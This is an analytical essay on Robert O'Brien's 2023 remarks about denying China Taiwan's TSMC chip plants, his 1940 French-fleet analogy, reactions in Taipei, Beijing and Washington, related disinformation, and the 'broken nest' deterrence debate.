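# Robert O'Brien's 2023 Remarks on Denying China Taiwan's TSMC Fabs

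## What did O'Brien say, and does the 1940 comparison fit?

In March 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former US National Security Advisor, said that the United States and its allies would never let China take the factories of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) if it invaded Taiwan and won. He cited as a precedent the British navy's attack in July 1940 on the fleet of France, which had been Britain's ally until the month before. Many people took him to mean that the United States would destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry rather than let China own it, and the remark caused a row in Taiwan.

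O'Brien was Donald Trump's National Security Advisor, the US president's chief aide on foreign and defence policy, from 2019 to 2021. He then went into private business, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Robert O'Brien* lists him as chairman of American Global Strategies, a consulting firm.

TSMC makes chips to other firms' designs, and its fabs (chip factories) in Taiwan have dominated the top end of the market for years. Schell, Diamond and Ellis, in *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, put the company's share of leading-edge chips at more than 90 percent when it was just opening a fab in Arizona. The Arizona site has grown since then, and PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) reported that a groundbreaking for another plant there was planned for 4 December 2026. AI hardware still depends heavily on Taiwan. According to the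 Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform draws on 150 partners in Taiwan, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip. The Arizona plants are unlikely to change this soon, according to the same article, because labour and water are short.

The most advanced fabs print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to draw the finest lines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines commercially.

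Taiwan's hold on chipmaking has led to the idea of a "silicon shield". In one version, China will not attack because it would lose too much, and in another, the United States would step in to protect the chip supply. O'Brien's remark cast doubt on the second version in particular, because it raised the possibility that the United States might keep the fabs from China without saving Taiwan.

### The remark and the retreat

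O'Brien spoke at the Global Security Forum, a conference the Soufan Center organised in Doha, Qatar. He joined by video, according to Asia Business Daily's *Former White House National Security Advisor*. His interviewer wrote up the conversation on 13 March in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023). O'Brien told him that America and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". He said that with the plants, China would be "like the new OPEC of silicon chips" and could control the world economy. When the interviewer asked whether the plants would be gone, O'Brien replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact."

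OPEC is a group of oil-exporting states that agree on how much to pump to push the world price up or down. If anything, the comparison understates TSMC's market power, because TSMC's share of advanced chips is far larger than OPEC's share of oil. It is weaker as an account of what China would gain. Any refinery can use captured oil, but TSMC makes chips from its customers' designs, so a captured fab would get no new Nvidia processors to make unless Nvidia kept sending designs. China would also have to keep the fabs running, which Taiwanese officials say it could not do. Destroying the fabs would cut off American buyers as thoroughly as a Chinese embargo would, but it would also deny China its own supply and the power to sell to some countries and refuse others.

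Semafor's headline goes further than the quotations under it. O'Brien named no plan or method, did not say who would act, and had been out of office for two years. Taken alone, his first sentence could describe a successful defence of the island, and his "intact" answer could refer to damage from stray missiles or Taiwanese sabotage. But he also cited the French fleet, which Britain shelled in 1940, so he probably had destruction in mind. The headline is therefore a fair inference, though it rests on one private citizen's prediction. The interviewer also inferred, on weaker grounds, that someone with O'Brien's former clearances probably knew whether a plan to end TSMC existed, but he acknowledged that O'Brien had not said so.

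Some later accounts understate or overstate O'Brien's remarks. Lin, a contributor to the Taiwanese crowd-sourced fact-checking site Cofacts, marked the headline's claim as misinformation, arguing that O'Brien had said only that the plants would be unlikely to survive an invasion intact. That omits his "never going to let" sentence and his reference to the French fleet. A Council on Foreign Relations article on threats to destroy TSMC describes O'Brien as "advocating" the destruction of the fabs, but in Doha he predicted what America would do without recommending anything.

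O'Brien had made the same point four months earlier, on 10 November 2022, at the Richard Nixon Foundation's Grand Strategy Summit in Washington. Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers* gives the day and month, and the year comes from the transcript in the foundation's *The Grand Strategy Summit* (2022), which dates the second day to 11 November 2022. The radio host Hugh Hewitt had asked whether China would order an attack on Taiwan within two years. O'Brien answered that Taiwan matters because of its position in the chain of islands off the Chinese coast, its chip industry and its democracy. According to the transcript, he said that if China took the factories intact, "which I don't think we would ever allow", it would have a tighter monopoly over chips than OPEC has over oil. He credited TSMC and the firms around it with 95 percent of the advanced chips Americans use.

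In his conversation with Hewitt, O'Brien mentioned the idea in passing and hedged it. When Hewitt then asked how to deter China, O'Brien talked about rebuilding the navy and air force, hypersonic weapons and higher Taiwanese defence spending, but did not mention the fabs. Army Technology nevertheless linked the remark to the 2021 "broken nest" paper, in which Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed deterring an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants.

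O'Brien backed away from the Semafor interview eleven days later, at a press conference in Taipei on 24 March. He was finishing a five-day visit to Taiwan, during which President Tsai Ing-wen gave him an award. FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023) reports that he said the industry would not survive a war with China, and that only China was threatening to invade. According to the channel's Chinese-language text, he explained that he had meant the industry's people, who would not want to stay and live in a totalitarian state.

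That explanation fits poorly with his remarks in Doha, where he spoke of factories and of an American resolve to keep them from China. Engineers who emigrate by choice require no such resolve, and their departure would not resemble the 1940 naval bombardment. His assurance that America would never invade Taiwan doesn't rule out a strike on a fab, because a strike is not an invasion. Still, anyone who cites O'Brien as evidence that America intended to destroy the plants is relying on a reading he publicly rejected within two weeks.

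### Mers-el-Kébir and Toulon

Britain and France had agreed that neither would make a separate peace. By the middle of June 1940 Germany had beaten the French army, and on 15 June the French government asked London for permission to find out what terms it could get. Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, described these events to the House of Lords, as recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record (*HL Deb 04 July 1940 vol 116 cc776-85*, 1940). London consented on condition that the French fleet first sail to British harbours, but the fleet did not sail. On 17 June Marshal Philippe Pétain formed a new government and asked for an armistice. Pétain, the navy's commander Admiral François Darlan and other leading figures all promised that Germany would never get the ships.

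The armistice terms of 22 to 24 June required most of the French fleet to return to France and disarm under German and Italian control. Germany declared that it would not use the ships in the war. The British government did not trust this declaration and doubted that France could resist if Germany broke it.

Varley (2024), in *Legitimising violence in the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir*, reconstructs what followed from Cabinet and Admiralty papers. On 3 July a British squadron under Vice-Admiral James Somerville arrived off Mers-el-Kébir, a French base near Oran in Algeria, and sent terms to the French commander there, Admiral Marcel Gensoul. He could:

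- sail with the British and go on fighting;
- sail to a British port with reduced crews, whom Britain would send home;
- sail to a French port in the West Indies, where the ships would disarm or pass into American care;
- sink his own ships within six hours.

If Gensoul took either of the first two courses, Britain would return the ships after the war or pay for any damage. If he refused all four, Somerville had orders to use force. The Cabinet did not want to offer Gensoul the option of putting his ships out of service where they lay, but it would accept that if he proposed it.

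Gensoul showed the British the secret orders that Darlan had issued on 24 June to keep the ships out of enemy hands, but by 5 p.m. he had conceded only that he would demobilise reservists the next morning. French ministers and admirals did not believe that Britain would carry out its threat. At 5.53 p.m. Somerville opened fire on the moored ships. The attack lasted nine minutes, according to the National Archives' *Mers-el-Kébir*. Varley reports that it sank one battleship, damaged five other ships and killed 1,297 French servicemen. Three days later British aircraft returned to attack a battle-cruiser that had run aground, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons in Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1940 vol 362 cc1087-92* (1940). France broke off relations, and its new government at Vichy moved towards collaboration with Germany.

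At Alexandria, unlike at Mers-el-Kébir, neither side fired on the other. Admiral Andrew Cunningham had presented a similar ultimatum to Admiral René-Émile Godfroy's French squadron. London ordered Cunningham to have the French crews reduced at once, but he ignored the order and kept talking. When Godfroy heard the news from Mers-el-Kébir and threatened to fight his way out, Cunningham appealed directly to the French sailors. Under pressure from his own crews, Godfroy discharged his fuel oil and put the ships in a non-combat condition.

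In Doha, O'Brien described Churchill as a lover of France who walked into the House of Commons "with tears streaming down his face" and received unanimous applause. Hansard's *HC Deb 04 July 1940 vol 362 cc1043-51* (1940) gives the speech in full. Churchill opens with "sincere sorrow" and says he had never seen a Cabinet discuss so grim a question. The record mentions neither tears nor applause, but newspapers of the time describe both. Papers Past's *Remarkable Enthusiasm As Commons Hear Churchill Announcement*, a report from New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes Churchill sitting down with tear-filled eyes as members sprang up and waved their order papers. Papers Past's *Tears in Eyes* also says the tears came as he sat down.

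O'Brien had the scene roughly right but moved Churchill's tears from the end of the speech to the beginning. The difference matters a little because, by the time Churchill sat down, he had moved on from the French ships to promise that Britain would fight on and never negotiate with Germany, and the House was cheering that promise too. He wanted the attack to send the same message. Varley argues that the wish to prove British resolve, above all to the United States, motivated the whole operation.

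Churchill told the Commons that every member of the Cabinet had agreed to the operation, but his admirals had not. Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the navy, advised against it on 24 June. Somerville telegraphed on 1 July that he and the other commanders in the Mediterranean opposed the use of force. Cunningham called the operation an "act of sheer treachery" in his memoirs.

Events at Toulon partly show what the French would have done if Britain had left the ships alone. In November 1942, after the Allies landed in North Africa, German troops moved into the unoccupied part of France and tried to seize the fleet at Toulon, its main base. On 27 November, as German troops entered the port, Admiral Jean de Laborde ordered his crews to sink their ships. Lecoq (2022), in *Toulon, 27 novembre 1942. Le sabordage de la Flotte*, counts nearly ninety ships lost and twelve French sailors killed, and traces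 the order to instructions from December 1940 that the navy had since repeated many times.

Darlan wrote to Churchill that this proved him right, but it is weaker evidence than he claimed. In July 1940 his orders were nine days old, and nobody could know whether crews would obey them with German soldiers on the quay. Even at Toulon, after almost two years of preparation, the French were lucky that the main German force got lost in the dockyard and arrived an hour late. Varley, who criticizes how the British attacked, still holds that Britain could not rely on verbal promises for its safety.

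### Testing the comparison

In both cases a friend owns something valuable that an enemy might take, but the friends are in very different positions. The French ships belonged to a state that had left the war, come to terms with the enemy and, in British eyes, broken a treaty. TSMC is a private company with shareholders around the world. In O'Brien's scenario, Taiwan would be the victim of the attack and would have broken no commitment to the United States. The United States would be destroying the livelihood of people President Biden had four times said it would defend, as O'Brien himself pointed out in Taipei. American firms also depend on the fabs, whereas Britain was not relying on the ships it sank.

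The British terms gave Gensoul four ways to keep his men alive, and three of them also kept his ships afloat, because the ships could sail elsewhere. TSMC can build new fabs in Arizona, but that takes years and has to happen before a war. Once an invasion had begun, the existing fabs could not be moved. They would have to be destroyed, by the owner or by someone else, unless they could be disabled as the French ships were at Alexandria. There the French kept their ships and gave up the fuel that made them dangerous. A fab that its operator had shut down remotely, or that foreign suppliers had cut off, would be in much the same state. This is also fab denial, in the sense of keeping working fabs out of China's hands by any means, and it needs no bombardment. O'Brien's comparison was to the attack on Gensoul's fleet, which came after talks failed.

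For the argument from necessity, the most important difference is how soon the enemy could use what it seized. Germany would have had trouble manning and arming French ships, whose equipment did not match its own. But a battle-cruiser afloat is a finished weapon, and Churchill told the Commons on 4 July to expect an attempt at invasion before very long. A fab needs a continuing supply of parts, materials and expert help from abroad, especially for its EUV machines. In October 2022 Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, said that China could seize this golden hen and still get no golden eggs. If he is right, an American president would have time to wait, which Churchill did not. O'Brien's analogy is much stronger if Chen is wrong.

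Churchill's moral case also depended on extreme stakes. He had argued since 1939 that in a "supreme emergency" Britain might set aside some of the laws it was fighting for, because a Nazi victory would be so much worse. O'Brien's case for denying China the fabs gets its extreme stakes from his OPEC argument. If China really could control the world economy, almost any measure to prevent that might look proportionate. A Chinese hold on advanced chips would be grave, but far less so than the conquest of Britain.

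The dead at Mers-el-Kébir were servicemen, and the Cabinet took more care with civilians. Varley records that it rejected a similar operation at Algiers because of the damage to the town, and would allow one at Oran only if civilian losses were not considerable. Civilians work in TSMC's fabs, which stand in science parks on the edge of large cities. Blowing up an empty fab might kill no one, but missiles fired at one that Chinese troops had seized with the night shift inside would kill civilians, whom the 1940 Cabinet tried to spare. O'Brien named no method, so his comparison leaves open whether civilians would be killed.

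Toulon bears on whether an outsider needs to act at all. The French navy had standing orders to scuttle its fleet there and did so as German troops arrived, with a hundredth of the deaths caused by the British attack. Taiwan's government has announced no such orders, and Army Technology reports that on 12 October 2022 Chen denied that its defence plans included destroying TSMC's plants. An American who feared the capture of working fabs would therefore have less assurance than Churchill, who had Darlan's promises and still refused to rely on them. Chen said the fabs would not need to be destroyed because production would stop once foreign suppliers withheld vital components. Whether O'Brien's precedent applies therefore depends more on whether a captured fab would run than on anyone's resolve to destroy it.

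## How did Taiwan, Beijing and Washington react?

### Taipei

O'Brien arrived in Taiwan a week after Semafor published his interview, leading a delegation from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank. On 21 March 2023 President Tsai Ing-wen gave him the Order of Brilliant Star with Special Grand Cordon. *President Tsai confers decoration on former White House National Security Advisor* (2023), published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, contains both their speeches. Tsai thanked him for his work in office, including promoting visits by US cabinet members and overseeing the declassification of the Six Assurances, promises the Reagan administration made to Taiwan in 1982. Neither Tsai nor O'Brien mentioned chips. O'Brien said he wanted to be very clear so that nobody could "twist our words", but he then denied that America was trying to change Taiwan's status, which was not what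 the row was about.

According to FTV News, he also visited both main parties during the trip. Tsai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) stresses Taiwan's separateness from China. The opposition Kuomintang (KMT), which leads the pan-Blue camp, wants closer ties with Beijing and tends to be warier of Washington.

The issue came up again in May, when a video clip spread of Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, saying the United States should tell China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're going to blow up TSMC". Reporters asked Defence Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng about it on 8 May, before a session of the legislature. According to Taiwan News, he answered that the armed forces are responsible for defending Taiwan's people, materials and strategic resources, and will not tolerate it if others "want to bomb this or that". He added that bombing any facility in Taiwan goes beyond the norms of defence,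 even for a defensive purpose.

Chiu was answering Moulton, six weeks after O'Brien had left Taiwan, although people sometimes cite his statement as Taiwan's reply to O'Brien. He was also talking only about bombing from outside, not about a remote shutdown or an order from Taiwan's own government to disable the machines.

FTV News' *Congressman’s ‘bomb TSMC’ remarks taken out of context* (2023) reports the parties' reactions. Hung Mong-kai, a KMT legislator, asked why anyone would destroy TSMC if a conflict broke out. He said it made owning a precious jade seem like a crime, alluding to a Chinese saying about an innocent man whose treasure gets him into trouble. Liu Shih-fang of the DPP blamed the clip on "cognitive warfare", the usual Taiwanese term for Chinese attempts to sway public opinion. Premier Chen Chien-jen, also of the DPP, said someone had edited the video to take Moulton's words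 out of context. None of the three defended the idea, though the DPP politicians objected to how it had reached Taiwan rather than to the idea itself.

Most of the outlets that used the clip to portray America as an unreliable ally were pan-Blue, according to Hioe (2023), a Taiwan-based writer critical of both Washington and Beijing. They were already complaining that Tsai was "giving away" TSMC by letting it build in Arizona, and the clip fit that complaint. Hioe thought Moulton had forgotten that Taiwan would have a say, since an American attack on the fabs would be an act of war and Taiwan's military would resist it.

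In 2022, before O'Brien's remarks, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because an invasion would cut the real-time connections with the outside world on which the factories depend. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing* repeated his words during the Moulton row. The company's founder, Morris Chang, told *60 Minutes* that a war would destroy TSMC along with everything else, according to yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* ("Would America or the Chinese Communist Party destroy TSMC in wartime?", 2026). Both men expected the fabs to stop without any American decision, and O'Brien said much the same when he backed away from his Doha remarks.

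### Beijing

Chinese officials had attacked the idea of destroying the fabs more than a year before O'Brien took it up. The "broken nest" paper came out in November 2021, and on 23 December the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body for Taiwan policy, put a full-page refutation on its website. McKinney, who co-wrote the paper, describes the refutation in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024). It drew on quotations from the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has extensive interests on the mainland. In the headline, which McKinney cites in Chinese, the office accused American scholars of inciting the DPP authorities to destroy TSMC themselves to prevent "unification by force". This is hostile but fairly accurate, since under the paper's proposal Taiwan would destroy the fabs if China attacked.

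Wang Shushen, a Taiwan specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also described the proposal correctly before condemning it. In his 2021 commentary *“焦土拒统”，何其荒唐* (“How Absurd to ‘Resist Unification by Scorched Earth’”), he took the paper as a sign that Americans had lost confidence in their ability to intervene. He wrote that Taiwan was both a chess piece and a discarded piece, two words that sound almost the same in Chinese.

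The version on social media was cruder. Doublethink Lab, an independent Taiwanese research group, found 2,900 items of "suspicious information" from Chinese actors or accounts, starting in December 2021. Robbins (2023) summarises the findings in *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips*, a post for the SOAS China Institute in London. Many items concerned TSMC, and one message was "The United States will blow up TSMC". By April 2022 the message was that America was "hollowing out" the company by moving it to the United States. Before Taiwan's local elections that November, posts claimed that the DPP was selling TSMC to the Americans and that a plane had taken off to carry it to the United States.

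Robbins believes that sources linked to China seeded these claims while hiding their identity, and that unwitting users then spread them. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), however, the hollowing-out rumour began in Taiwan, and media groups tied to the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party's arm for winning over outsiders, exaggerated it.

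The effect of all this is harder to establish, because a count of 2,900 items indicates how much effort went into them but not how many people believed them. The DPP did badly in the November 2022 elections, but Robbins acknowledges that the reasons may have been unrelated, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute considers it difficult to prove that Chinese campaigns have changed opinion.

McKinney, rather than Robbins, says that the words "in response to a Chinese invasion" were omitted "almost without fail". The slogan itself did omit them, but Chinese state media often kept a vaguer version of the condition. In February 2023, Global Times' *Distrust grows toward Washington amid revelation of US’ ‘destruction of Taiwan’ plan* said that America was considering destroying the island "in the event of a military conflict" with the mainland. This wording made war a condition but didn't mention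 that China would have started it.

That article was based on a joke tweeted on 15 February 2023 by Garland Nixon, a Washington radio host who works for the Russian state broadcaster Sputnik. Nixon wrote that President Biden had told people to wait until they saw "our plan for the destruction of Taiwan". VOA's *No Joke* traced the tweet to a series of 46 satirical posts, all beginning "BREAKING NEWS". Alex Tsai, a former KMT legislator, translated the tweet and shared it on 21 February, and Taiwanese outlets rushed to report the story based on his post. Taiwan's foreign ministry called the story false the next day (Taipei Times, 2023). By then Chinese state media accounts were circulating it on the social network Weibo, where one hashtag drew 150 million views within days. On 24 February Wang Wenbin, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the United States needed to "offer a clear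 explanation".

Nixon said in a video on 25 February that anyone who followed him knew he was being satirical. A week later people were sharing the broken nest paper and calling it new evidence of Biden's plan. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳「拜登的滅台計劃」不是謠言* (2023) rated the claim false. The paper contains no Biden plan, and Arthur Ding, an emeritus professor at National Chengchi University in Taipei, told the fact-checkers that the paper gave its authors' personal opinion.

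Qin Gang spoke on 7 March at a press conference that the South China Morning Post's *China’s ‘two sessions’ 2023* (2023) describes as his first as foreign minister. He asked why the United States professed to want peace "while covertly formulating a plan for the 'destruction of Taiwan'", as translated by the state broadcaster CGTN (2023), even though Nixon had explained the joke ten days earlier. Qin cannot have been responding to the Semafor interview, which came out six days later, though readers who see the two quotations together might assume he was.

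After 13 March, Chinese commentators could cite a former National Security Advisor instead of the tweet. The Global Times commentary *US 'chip war' puts Taiwan's semiconductor sector in tough position* (16 March 2023) called threats against the fabs a kind of "economic fascism" and accused the DPP of servility to Washington. It also conceded that the idea "may be to some extent exaggerated" and that O'Brien had already toned down his words.

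The day after Tsai decorated O'Brien, a reporter from *Macau Monthly* asked Wang Wenbin for comment. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on March 22, 2023* (2023), Wang replied that O'Brien had recently argued that the US "should" destroy the factories. He said that honouring such a man showed that the DPP authorities did not mean it when they said they loved Taiwan: "The truth is they have been selling Taiwan away." The word "should" turned O'Brien's prediction into a recommendation. CGTN's *Mainland criticizes DPP authorities for selling Taiwan's interest* (2023) uses "would rather destroy", which is closer to what O'Brien said, but it also reports that Wang accused O'Brien of trumpeting the "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". That phrase, which is not in the ministry's English transcript, combines Nixon's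 joke and O'Brien's prediction into one plan.

By August 2026 some of the commentary from the Chinese side had changed from warnings to promises. Hupan Kanju (湖畔看局), an account that comments on Taiwan affairs and that yam News links to Beijing, proposed three guarantees that would apply after unification. TSMC would keep its property rights and the freedom to run its business, it would gain access to the mainland market, and smaller suppliers and ordinary households would share in the growth. The account argued that TSMC's real security would come from deep integration with mainland industry.

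A social-media account cannot bind the Chinese government, and the guarantees cover ownership and customers but not the foreign machines and parts the fabs need. They do show that someone on Beijing's side thinks it worth telling Taiwanese people that the company would survive unification and keep operating. The yam News article also shows how the American idea has changed in the retelling. It opens by stating that "the American side" has declared since 2021 that it would destroy TSMC if China attacked. This keeps the condition but attributes to the United States a proposal by two scholars, who wanted Taiwan's own leaders to make the threat. The article mentions those leaders only further down.

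### Washington

Moulton made the remark about blowing up TSMC on 2 May 2023 at a conference of the Milken Institute, a Californian think tank, when asked how American chip policy might deter China. He immediately said he was "just throwing that out" as an example of the debate, not necessarily as the best strategy, and added that the Taiwanese "really don't like this idea". When Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected to the cost, he told her he was not promoting the idea.

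In the rest of his remarks, as FTV News reports them, Moulton argued that the United States could stop an invasion and that letting China have Taiwan would be disastrous. He also worried that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in America, would make war more likely if Beijing took it as a sign that Americans no longer needed Taiwan's chips, because China would then conclude that America would not defend the island. So the clip misrepresented him, as Premier Chen said. But Moulton also told the audience that American policymakers were "actually" debating such ideas, and Taiwanese viewers had reason to find that alarming even in context.

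Elbridge Colby did advocate destroying the fabs. He had been a Pentagon official in Trump's first term and was out of government when the clip appeared. Hioe noted in *Bad Taiwan Takes* that Colby had approvingly reposted the clip from Carl Zha, an influencer who was circulating it to show that Taiwan could not trust America. Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's undersecretary of defense for policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed if China invades Taiwan* collects Colby's posts. In May 2023 he wrote of the choice to destroy the fabs: "Sorry but that's not just a Taiwanese decision." Early in 2024 he wrote that "disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan", meaning the least anyone should expect. According to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*, he also argued that if Taiwan was unwilling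 to destroy the company, China would see a lack of resolve and be more likely to invade.

Chiu said Taiwan's forces would not tolerate outsiders bombing the island's facilities. Colby's position conflicts with this, because he denied that the choice was Taiwan's alone. His word "disabling" could mean something short of bombing, but Hioe (2025) describes him as having suggested that the US bomb TSMC. Hioe also reports alarm and anger in Taiwan.

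The posts mattered more once Trump chose Colby to run policy at the Pentagon. On 15 January 2025, Chen Binhua, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, said that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, to be destroyed if they could not have it. Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025) reports his comments and quotes Colby's 2023 post correctly. At his confirmation hearing on 4 March, Colby told senators that Taiwan's fall "would be a disaster for American interests". The Taipei Times (2025) reported that he was "profoundly disturbed" by Taiwan's apparent reluctance to raise defence spending towards 10 percent of GDP. The Senate confirmed him in April by 54 votes to 45, according to the Taipei Times (2025). He had written the posts as a private citizen, so they are evidence of his views before he took office, not of a Pentagon plan.

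Official statements reveal less than these remarks do. On 22 February 2023 Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said there was "nothing to this alleged report", but he was answering a question about Nixon's tweet, which did not mention TSMC. A more relevant Bloomberg article from October 2022, which Robbins summarises, reported "purely hypothetical" American planning for the worst case, including the evacuation of chip engineers, and said that the scorched-earth scheme was "not something under consideration". Former officials with Pentagon ties told Bloomberg that the Biden administration should draw up such a plan, so they probably did not know of one. The article is decent evidence that no plan existed in late 2022, but it does not rule out a later one. Neither Kritenbrink's answer nor the Bloomberg report is a formal denial that covers the fabs.

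### The argument about trust

The day after Chiu spoke, David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that Americans should stop talking about destroying TSMC. He called such talk a gift to Communist Party propagandists. He wrote that Beijing wants Taiwanese people to conclude that America sees them as a pawn, because people who expect to be abandoned may vote for leaders willing to accept China's terms. They may also be less willing to fight for an island that their ally is prepared to wreck.

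McKinney replied that the propaganda had misrepresented the proposal. He said that he and Harris wanted Taiwan's leaders to announce that they would not let the industry fall into an adversary's hands, with the United States supporting them rather than acting on its own. He argued that by presenting this as an American plot, Beijing divided the two governments and discredited a threat that might have deterred it. He counts Taiwanese leaders' denunciations of the supposed plot among the campaign's successes.

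This is a good defence of the 2021 paper, but not of what Americans said afterwards. O'Brien's prediction was about America and its allies, and Colby said outright that the decision was not only Taiwan's. Chiu was responding to something a congressman had actually said, though the clip left out his caveats. These remarks gave Taiwanese voters reason to worry about American intentions in 2023, even without Chinese disinformation.

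Sacks's argument has a different weakness. American restraint would not have prevented the biggest propaganda success of early 2023, because it began with a radio host's joke and Qin used it before O'Brien's interview appeared. Restraint would, however, have left the story without supporting evidence. When fact-checkers exposed the tweet, the people spreading it could cite a real paper in a US Army journal and, two weeks later, a former National Security Advisor.

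## Would threatening to destroy the fabs deter an invasion?

Sacks and McKinney also disagree about whether a threat to destroy the fabs would keep China from invading. The argument depends on the distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, which Sisson (2022) applies to Taiwan in *Taiwan and the Dangerous Illogic of Deterrence by Denial*. Deterrence by denial means convincing China that it would lose, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that even a victory would leave it worse off. Destroying the fabs would not stop a landing, so the threat to deny them to China is deterrence by punishment, despite the word "deny".

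### The broken nest proposal

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris 2021) starts from the premise that denial is failing. McKinney and Harris think China's armed forces could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States fought to defend it. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. If that is roughly right, China could conquer Taiwan before help arrived. McKinney and Harris believe restoring the old balance would take an all-out arms race, which America could not easily win.

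Roger Cliff, a specialist on China's military at the US Army War College, rejects this premise. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast episode named after the paper, Cliff (2022) says he concluded in a 2015 book that China could not conquer Taiwan in the near term, and that focused American spending could keep it that way. The 14-hour figure is one unnamed analyst's account of a goal, which is weak support for a strategy that accepts the island's probable loss. But deterrence depends on what Beijing believes, and McKinney and Harris also point to Chinese strategists' growing confidence that China would win.

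America already threatens a kind of punishment, since a war over Taiwan might spread to the Chinese mainland. McKinney and Harris consider that threat too dangerous to carry out and therefore hard to believe. They want penalties that do not require American forces to fight. Their title comes from a Chinese proverb: "Beneath a broken nest, how (can) there be any whole eggs?" Under their plan, China could still take Taiwan but would find the island not worth having.

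McKinney and Harris's best-known proposal is a "targeted scorched-earth strategy", under which Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants. If Taiwan carried out the threat, China would lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a war. McKinney and Harris cite an estimate that China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. They suggest an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would promise refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their evacuation. In an earlier War College podcast episode, also called *Broken Nest*, McKinney said in December 2021 that plants can be rebuilt in time if the people who know how to run them survive.

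Taiwan would also publish plans to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including the Shanghai plant of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a leading Chinese chipmaker. The United States, South Korea and other allies would prepare to stop all chip exports to China.

Other parts of the package have little to do with chips. Taiwan would buy mobile missile launchers and sea mines, and prepare its people for civil disobedience and guerrilla war under occupation, which might spread violence to the mainland. The United States might signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris call destroying TSMC the most effective way to make Taiwan costly to hold, but they say that none of the punishments in the package would be enough alone. Critics who object that destroying TSMC would not by itself deter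 Beijing are therefore disputing a claim that McKinney and Harris never made.

McKinney and Harris combine the threats with reassurances, because Beijing also has to weigh what it loses by waiting. They think this "cost of restraint" is rising as Taiwanese people identify less with China. They want Washington to say plainly that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support independence. Washington could later reduce its forces in the region, but only once the punishments were credible. McKinney told the podcast that he hoped only to keep the peace for about a decade, without settling the dispute. The paper quotes Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not take Taiwan back at that moment because "it's not wantable", complaining that it was full of counter-revolutionaries. McKinney and Harris would like Mao's successors to decide against taking Taiwan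 too, though for different reasons.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force criticised the proposal early in 2022 in Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* and then in a formal response. US Army War College's *Parameters* (2022) lists the response in its Spring issue, along with a reply from McKinney and Harris. According to Cliff's summary of the response, Chan argued that most Taiwanese tell pollsters they want to keep the island's ambiguous status, so Beijing loses almost nothing by waiting. He added that Washington already offers the recommended reassurances. Cliff agrees with the second point, which is fair as far as the diplomatic language goes. A smaller American force in the region would be a new reassurance, but it would also make an invasion easier.

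McKinney and Harris cite Sweden as their precedent for the scorched-earth threat. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to destroy its own iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany needed the ore for its arms industry and never invaded. How much the threat contributed is unclear, because Sweden sold Germany ore for most of the war and Hitler could get it without fighting. The case is therefore better evidence that a threat works when peace is also tolerable than that a threat works alone. China gains less from peace than Germany did, since the United States restricts Chinese access to the most advanced chips.

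The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that deterrence means holding the enemy's assets hostage, not your own. The Swedish case helps answer this objection, because Sweden's threat against its own mines had some force when Germany wanted their ore. The article makes a stronger point about the missiles aimed at Shanghai, arguing that Taiwan would have to justify attacking civilian factories under the laws of war.

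### Who would carry out the threat, and when?

O'Brien's prediction in Doha and the broken nest paper both involve ruined fabs, but they have little else in common. The paper proposes a peacetime threat that Taiwan itself would carry out, while O'Brien was predicting what America and its allies would do once deterrence had failed. This difference greatly affects the risk of a wider war. McKinney and Harris write that their strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that China's leaders would interpret as an act of war. Those leaders would very likely interpret an American strike on a fab full of Chinese troops as one.

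Before a war, Taiwan gains from threatening to destroy the fabs, but once Chinese troops have landed, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would destroy the livelihood of Taiwan's own people. Destroying the fabs could not stop an invasion already under way, a possibility the National Interest article raises, and McKinney and Harris do not expect it to. Taiwanese leaders might therefore hesitate to do it, especially if they were bargaining over terms of surrender, and Beijing might expect them to hesitate.

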